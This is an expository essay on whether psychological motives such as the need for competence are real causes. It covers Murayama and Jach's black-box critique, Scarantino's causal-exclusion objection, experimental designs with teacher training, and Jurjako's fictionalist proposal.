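The product P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success, is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and only 0.09 when P is 0.9 or 0.1. People who mainly fear failure find tasks of middling difficulty the most threatening. Murayama and Jach are right that the formula doesn't explain how anyone arrives at P, but the theory still predicts that two pupils with the same chance of success will choose different tasks if one hopes to succeed and the other fears failing. Experimenters could likewise test the claims in Miller's diagram of thirst before anyone had found the neurons.

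### Two readings of a questionnaire

Researchers usually measure high-level motives by asking people how far they agree with certain statements and adding up the answers. Suppose pupils rate, from 1 to 7, how much they enjoy finding things out, how often they ask questions and how much they read at home. Suppose also that pupils with higher average ratings get better marks, even after researchers allow for other influences. The usual interpretation is that a single inner motivation produces all three answers and the better marks.

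Murayama and Jach propose instead that enjoying discoveries, asking questions and reading are parts of a process, and that each part may affect marks directly. The average then indicates how well the process is working. It is useful for prediction, but it does not measure something separate that causes these parts.

The readings differ about what would happen if a teacher changed one of the answers, for example by requiring every pupil to ask three questions a lesson. If asking questions is only a sign of motivation, the pupils' ratings will go up and their marks will stay the same, just as warming a thermometer does not warm the room. If asking questions helps produce good marks, the marks should rise.

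On the second reading there may also be no answer to the question of how much motivation matters. Ignoring any influence of one part on another, suppose that

marks = constant + 3 × enjoyment + 1 × questions + 2 × reading

A pupil's average rating goes up by one point if any one of her three answers goes up by three. She gains nine marks if that answer is about enjoyment, six if it is about reading and three if it is about questions. A researcher who reported that one point of motivation was worth six marks would be mixing these effects, and the figure might be quite different in another school.

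This reading would also explain why two measures of the same motive often give different results. A psychologist who believes in a single inner motive has to decide which measure is wrong. On Murayama and Jach's view, both may be right because they reflect different parts of the process. As with disagreements between measures of thirst, this explanation needs its own test, so researchers would have to say in advance which part each measure reflects.

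### Whether the need is a cause

Scarantino thinks that the need for competence causes behaviour, whatever the mechanism. On the interventionist account of causation, which Murayama and Jach appear to accept, the need is a cause if changing it is an effective way of changing behaviour. Even if the need affects the girl's behaviour only through a process that places a value on information, changing her need would still change how much she explores.

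He also argues that the critique's reasoning would lead to unacceptable conclusions if applied more widely. Both sides use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, someone might multiply 23 by 14 by adding 23 fourteen times, or by adding 23 × 10 and 23 × 4. Both methods compute the same thing, but an experimenter could tell them apart by timing, since only the first should take about twice as long for 23 × 28. Murayama and Jach want psychologists to describe the steps behind motivated behaviour. Scarantino takes them to believe that once psychologists have a lower-level explanation, the need no longer counts as a cause.

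Philosophers call this reasoning causal exclusion. If the lower-level process is enough to produce the behaviour, the need seems to cause nothing. But the girl's neurons are also enough to produce her behaviour, so by the same reasoning the process causes nothing. The molecules in her neurons would then exclude the neurons, and so on down, until only the lowest level of physics caused anything. Murayama and Jach could hardly accept this, because the computational processes they propose would cause nothing either.

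Exclusion is a poor reason to deny that needs are causes. The interventionist account requires rival causes to stay fixed, but the process that the girl's need consists of is not a rival cause, so it doesn't matter that nobody could change the need while holding that process fixed. In the same way, hot water cooks an egg even though nobody can heat water without making its molecules move faster. A cook doesn't have to hold that motion fixed, because it is what the heat consists of.

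Murayama and Jach could give a better reason. An egg cooks the same way in 90-degree water whether gas or electricity heated the water, so we can speak of the effect of the temperature. In the invented questionnaire, a one-point rise had three different effects depending on how it came about. If the need for competence is like that, each of its parts may be a cause, but the need as a whole has no single effect.

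Scarantino has a similar complaint about the need for competence. He compares "water" with "air". Chemists can state laws about water because it is all H₂O, but air is too mixed for that. He points out that Murayama and Jach offer no evidence that needs in general are like air, and that they even praise the predictions researchers can make from needs. But he thinks the need for competence in particular covers too much. Psychologists use it to explain both a student who explores different subjects before choosing a degree and a rat that explores a maze. The student and the rat may compute something similar, but probably by different steps and certainly with different brains. So Scarantino agrees with Murayama and Jach that the need may not be one thing, though they disagree about whether it is a cause.

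### Changing the teacher or changing the pupil

Some commentators think experiments have already shown that needs are causes. Murayama and Jach attribute this argument to Scarantino and to Sheldon and Ryan, and reply that an experiment can show that an intervention, such as training teachers to behave differently, works without showing that it works through the need.

Suppose researchers randomly choose which of a group of teachers receive training. The trained teachers learn to point out what pupils have got right and to set harder problems as the pupils improve. Over a term, their pupils attempt 12 optional puzzles each, while the other teachers' pupils attempt 8. Unless the difference is due to chance, the training must have caused it, but it could have done so in several ways.

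| What the training changed | Why a pupil does more puzzles | Has her need for competence changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Time set aside for puzzles | She has more opportunity | No |
| Feedback on her work | She now expects to succeed | No, only a belief |
| The teacher's manner | She wants to please the teacher | No, this is another motive |
| How much mastery matters to her | She wants to get better at puzzles | Yes |

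The researchers might try to separate these by asking pupils how competent they feel. Suppose the trained teachers' pupils average 4 on a scale where the others average 3, and within each group a pupil who scores one point higher attempts three more puzzles. Researchers commonly multiply the two figures, 1 × 3, and attribute three of the four extra puzzles to the feeling of competence. However, only the teachers were assigned by lot, so pupils may feel competent because they have done more puzzles. The figures could then be the same even if feeling competent led nobody to attempt more puzzles.

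The questionnaire also measures how competent a pupil feels, which shows whether her need has been satisfied but not how strong it was. The comparison with thirst also fails because a mouse that has drunk enough loses interest in water, while Deci and Ryan expect a pupil who feels competent to become keener. She would be expected to become keener if success were a reward that made her value the activity more, as in Murayama's framework. Deci and Ryan could answer that the need stays the same and that success shows her which activities will satisfy it. But then the training changed her beliefs about puzzles, not her need, so the experiment did not test the need.

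To test the need, experimenters would have to change how much mastery matters to a pupil without changing her opportunities, her chances of success or her feelings about the teacher. Researchers have done something like this with thirst by shining light on a few neurons. With pupils, experimenters could try a less direct method. After the training, a stranger could offer each pupil a choice between two activities. She would be equally likely to succeed at either, but only one would teach her anything new. The choices should include swimming and cooking as well as maths. If the training had strengthened a general need, pupils should prefer the instructive activity in all three subjects. If they preferred it only in maths, the training would have raised the value of one sort of information, as the framework predicts. Even then, a pupil's wish to get better at maths could be a real cause of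 what she did.

### Useful fictions

Jurjako (2025), in *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, thinks that the black-box problem rests on a confusion between two kinds of explanation. A personal explanation gives someone's reasons, and it can stop once we understand why the action seemed worth doing to her. A subpersonal explanation describes the processes in her that enabled those reasons to move her to act. "She wanted to master the puzzle" may be complete as a personal explanation. Describing how her brain assigns values to information answers a different question and doesn't show that the personal explanation was incomplete.

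He also finds a tension between Murayama and Jach's claims that high-level motives are emergent properties of mental processes and that people construct them by interpreting behaviour. If such a motive is an emergent regularity, it is real, even if it doesn't start behaviour. If it is an interpretation that wrongly credits the regularity with starting behaviour, it refers to nothing real. Murayama and Jach suggest a way to combine the two claims when they describe motivation as a "label for an emergent property". The regularity would then be real and only the label would be our own. But whether a statement that uses the label is true still depends on what the speaker means by it. The statement that the girl has a need for competence can be true if it means only that she tends to explore, persist and look for feedback, but it may be false if it means that one inner force produces all three.

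Jurjako's solution is fictionalism. He suggests that high-level motives are useful fictions in the stories people tell about what causes their actions. Demeter proposed treating all talk of beliefs and desires this way, but Jurjako's concern here is narrower. He compares high-level motives to the equator, the average person and the ideal gas law. People can use such ideas to predict and organize facts without believing that they describe the world exactly. A story about motives can also change behaviour, because it carries a culture's ideas about how people ought to behave.

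The three comparisons support different views. No line runs around the earth at the equator, but a sailor who says she crossed it says something true. Nobody is the average person, but a claim about how many children the average person has is true if the arithmetic is right. The ideal gas law, by contrast, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every gas. Physicists can rely on it because they know roughly when it fails, such as at high pressure. If the need for competence is like the equator or the average person, "fiction" is a misleading word for it, and Dennett or a dispositionalist could call the pattern real. If it is like an ideal gas, psychologists need to know when it will mislead them, and they are most likely to find out by describing the underlying process.

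In their response, Murayama and Jach accept Jurjako's description of their position but deny that it makes motives meaningless by-products or mere stories that people tell after the event. They think a hypothetical motive can guide research and help people design interventions, and that it plays a significant part in everyday understanding. They also concede to Scarantino that they should not have illustrated their view with ordinary people's inferences, since scientists posit motives for scientific purposes.

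Fictionalism is hard to reconcile with Murayama and Jach's claim, in the same response, that lower-level processes realize the function of motivation constructs, which they say is to cause behaviour. If those processes fill the causal role of the need for competence, Lewis would conclude that psychologists had discovered what the need is, as they did with thirst. To remain fictionalists, Murayama and Jach would have to say that nothing fills the role well enough. The strongest evidence for that would be an intervention that changed exploring, persisting or seeking feedback without changing the other two. Their model allows for this, but they do not report an experiment that shows it.

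A person's belief that she has a need for competence could also affect what she enjoys and chooses. Murayama and Jach suggest that a person might come to enjoy studying partly because she thinks of herself as highly motivated to achieve. If a teacher tells the girl that she loves a challenge, believing it may lead her to choose a harder puzzle next time, even if she had no general need for competence before. To find out whether she already had the need, a researcher would have to know which puzzles she chose before anyone told her what she was like.
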